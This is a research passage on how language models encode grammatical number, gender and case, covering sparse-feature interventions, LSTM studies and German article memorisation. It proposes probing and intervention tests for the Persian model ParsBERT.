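Solinsky and Pakhomov ran one of the most detailed tests of a grammatical feature that the language marks. They searched for sparse features that take different values in pairs of phrases such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They then set a sparse feature in one phrase to its value in the other, and measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs.

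Suppose the preference for singular verbs is 2 after "the dog" and −1 after "the dogs". If lowering the "plural" sparse feature on *dogs* raises the preference from −1 to 0.9, it closes 1.9 points of the 3-point gap, or 63%. The next table gives this percentage for the most effective sparse feature in each model's input vectors, measured on sentences with a prepositional phrase.

| Model | "Plural" removed from a plural noun | "Plural" added to a singular noun |
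|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 33% | 67% |

Removing a single "plural" sparse feature moves each model a good part of the way towards singular verbs. The researchers looked just as carefully for sparse features of singular nouns but found only one that mattered in the input vectors of the three models. But they found a strong sparse feature that promotes singular verbs. In Pythia, this feature is active by default, and plural nouns lead the model to plural verbs mainly by suppressing it.

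Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a privative encoding, in which one value has a mark and the other is the lack of that mark. A model with a privative encoding of number treats a noun as singular unless something indicates that it is plural. In a binary encoding, each value would have its own mark.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the autoencoder. A linear probe works equally well whether a direction places singular and plural nouns at 0 and 1 or at −1 and 1, because the two versions differ only in scale and by a constant. An autoencoder adds its own constant and is trained to keep few items active, so it can save an item by leaving the more common value unmarked, however the model encodes number. The Llama results also don't fit a simple account, since adding "plural" had a larger effect there than removing it.

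Two studies of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, found similar defaults without using autoencoders. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) separated the effect of the words in a sentence from the effect of the constants the network adds regardless of input. In sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, the constants alone gave the correct verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects and at most 7% of plural ones. Without the constants, the network chose the correct verb for nearly all plural subjects but only 60% to 73% of singular ones. The constants also favoured *he* over *she*.

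The default is not always the more frequent form. *He* was nearly four times as common as *she* in the training text, but the plural verb forms were more than five times as common as the singular ones. The verb comparison may be misleading, because an English plural form such as *greet* is usually also the infinitive.

*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) trained eight networks on French Wikipedia, then switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn and tested gender agreement in sentences such as *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue"). Each network had between one and five units critical for agreement, and switching one off cut accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences. The critical units differed between networks.

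Switching off these units damaged feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues interpret masculine as the default, but also suggest that it may be stored redundantly. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because under either one, masculine agreement wouldn't depend on any single unit.

Privative encoding makes it harder to search for a missing value. Suppose a French model puts feminine nouns at 1 on some direction and masculine nouns at 0. A Persian model with no gender might put every noun at 0 on a comparable direction, so "masculine" and "no gender" would look the same. If every noun were near 0, a classifier that labels such nouns masculine would still be right about the 67% of Arabic nouns in Schröter and Basirat's data that are masculine. But it would get every feminine noun wrong, and its usable information would be zero.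 Researchers should therefore report results for each value separately.

### German articles by rule or by memory

Even a model trained on German may not use general rules to choose articles. Drechsel and colleagues tested this in six models by changing the weights instead of the activity. For a masked article, they computed how the weights would have to change to make the model prefer another article. They then trained a small network to condense these changes into one direction for each pair of gender and case combinations, without affecting the other combinations.

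One direction came from the feminine accusative, which takes *die*, and the feminine genitive, which takes *der*. Moving GermanBERT's weights towards *die* raised the probability of *die* in the feminine genitive by an average of 1.85 percentage points, as intended. The probability also rose by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative. The masculine nominative shares only the form *der* with the training examples, which were all feminine and either accusative or genitive.

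Another test used the feminine and masculine nominative and moved the weights towards *der*. If this made the model treat feminine nouns as masculine, *der* should become less likely in the dative, where masculine nouns take *dem*. Instead, *der* became more likely there in every model except Llama, the largest. Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models memorise less.

They also compared the 1,000 most affected weights for different directions. For directions that swapped the same two articles, the average overlap reached 75% to 90%, depending on the articles, compared with 39% in a control group whose combinations all had different articles. They conclude that the models choose articles partly from memorised associations between articles and contexts, rather than by rules alone.

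This is good evidence that the weights affecting article choice are partly tied to particular words, but it doesn't rule out an abstract encoding of case and gender in earlier layers. Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would need a last step to turn "feminine genitive" into *der*, and changing the weights at that step could affect every combination of case and gender that uses *der*. Also, as the researchers acknowledge, the method can describe only changes along a single direction.

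The result matters for a Persian model because the German model is supposed to be the upper reference. If the German model partly memorises German articles, its correct answers don't show that it has one general encoding of case to compare the Persian model against.

### No gendered Persian form to measure

All these tests measure a choice between two forms, such as *is* and *are* or *bleu* and *bleue*. Persian has no grammatical gender, so a Persian model never has to choose between forms by gender. Researchers can change a direction that predicts German gender and watch the Persian output, but they cannot use grammar to predict which Persian word should change.

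*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes a score for the gap between what a probe finds and what a model uses. The score is the probe's accuracy above chance minus the effect of an intervention, both scaled from 0 to 1. A probe score of 0.8 and an intervention effect of 0.1 give a gap of 0.7. The paper suggests that features found only in some types of language tend to have large gaps. But if a language has no output that depends on the feature, the intervention's effect is undefined, and entering it as 0 would automatically produce a large gap.

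One substitute is to mask an article in a German sentence and see whether the Persian model prefers *der* or *den*. As with minimal pairs, a good score would suggest that German had leaked into the training data. A model that scored badly might still represent case without having learned which German word to produce.

Persian marks some direct objects with *-rā*, so case can be tested through the model's output. A researcher could find the direction from nominative to accusative nouns in ParsBERT's vectors for German, add it to the vector for a Persian noun, and test whether the model assigns a higher probability to *-rā* after that noun. If it does, ParsBERT may treat German accusatives partly as it treats Persian objects. For the dative, the test could use the Persian preposition *be* ("to").

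The *-rā* test would need several controls:

- Random directions of the same length, and directions calculated from shuffled case labels, should have less effect.
- The German sentences should include objects placed before the verb, as in *den Mann sieht der Hund*. Otherwise the direction might represent a noun's position in the sentence.
- The German nouns should be equally definite in both cases, because *-rā* also depends on definiteness.
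- The same method should work on something Persian marks. Persian verbs change with their subject, as in *xaridam* ("I bought"), so swapping activity between sentences with different subjects should change the verb.

Gender is harder to test because Persian pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) steers models towards masculine, feminine or neutral wording by switching off neurons for the other categories, which works because the models can produce gendered words. A Persian model could still produce words such as "mother" or "father". If a direction found using German nouns for objects changed which of these it produced, that would suggest the model links German feminine nouns with women. Persian has no comparable pair of words for the neuter.

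The last substitute is brief training. A researcher could freeze the Persian model's layers and teach it only German token vectors, as Artetxe and colleagues did with other languages, so that it could choose between German articles. The researcher would pick the direction for case before this training and delete it afterwards. If the model's choice of articles got much worse after the deletion, but deleting random directions did little harm, the model would be using something that its layers already computed. Repeating the procedure on frozen layers with random weights would show how much of this depends on training in Persian. The test sentences would also have to keep the token vectors from revealing case, for instance by using feminine and neuter nouns, whose articles are the same in the nominative and accusative.

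### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

| Result | What it supports | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | The vectors contain information about the label | Untrained model, unseen words, training corpus free of the test language |
| An intervention changes the output | The model's output depends on the changed activity | Random units or directions, unrelated text, values that occur in ordinary sentences |
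| A probe fails | This probe couldn't recover the label from these data | Model trained on the test language, intact tokens, another label that the probe can recover |
| An intervention fails | The changed units aren't necessary for this output | Larger sets of units, a feature on which the same method works |
| No selective neuron turns up | No single unit passed the chosen threshold | Information curves, separate results for each value |

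A successful probe on German therefore supports only a claim about a Persian model's vectors until an intervention shows that they affect what the model does. The intervention also has to match the model's normal behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a sparse feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases such as "the men that the dog sees". But in ordinary use, its value there followed the number of *dog* rather than *men*, so it wasn't how the model made the verb agree with *men*. A sparse feature counts as evidence only if it varies with the grammatical value in ordinary sentences and changing it within its normal range changes the output.

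Random controls can overturn a result that looks convincing. In one attention head, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that 11.0% of the sparse features they tested cut the link between plural nouns and plural verbs by more than half. Random directions did so 11.6% of the time, and they dropped that part of the analysis. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds a control on the output, keeping the same sentences but replacing the target words with arbitrary ones. A well-calibrated intervention should not reliably produce those words.

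A probe's failure is informative only if the probe could have succeeded. If a probe for German case fails on ParsBERT, a Persian model, but succeeds on a German model with the same tokenizer and amount of labelled text, case is probably less accessible in ParsBERT. If the probe also can't recover parts of speech from ParsBERT, the model may have been unable to process the German text at all. Neither result rules out an encoding that a more flexible probe could find.

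A neuron's layer also affects what its selectivity means. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have" through feed-forward neurons. At *secretaries*, the influential neurons were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At *cars*, just before the verb, they were in very late layers and responded to whether the coming verb was singular or plural. In ParsBERT, Basirat and colleagues found that the number of neurons selective for the accusative and locative increases mainly in the final layer. The model uses that layer to predict Persian words, so these neurons may reflect which token it is about to choose.

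A missing selective neuron is the weakest of these results. The information may be spread over many neurons, as the earlier counts showed, or the value without a selective neuron may be the default. Most of the gender neurons that Basirat and colleagues found in ParsBERT respond to the neuter, which might look like a privative encoding with neuter as the marked value. To test this, a researcher would have to change the neuter neurons and check whether German neuter nouns then look masculine or feminine to a probe that doesn't use those neurons. Using only German sentences would prevent differences in script from affecting the test.
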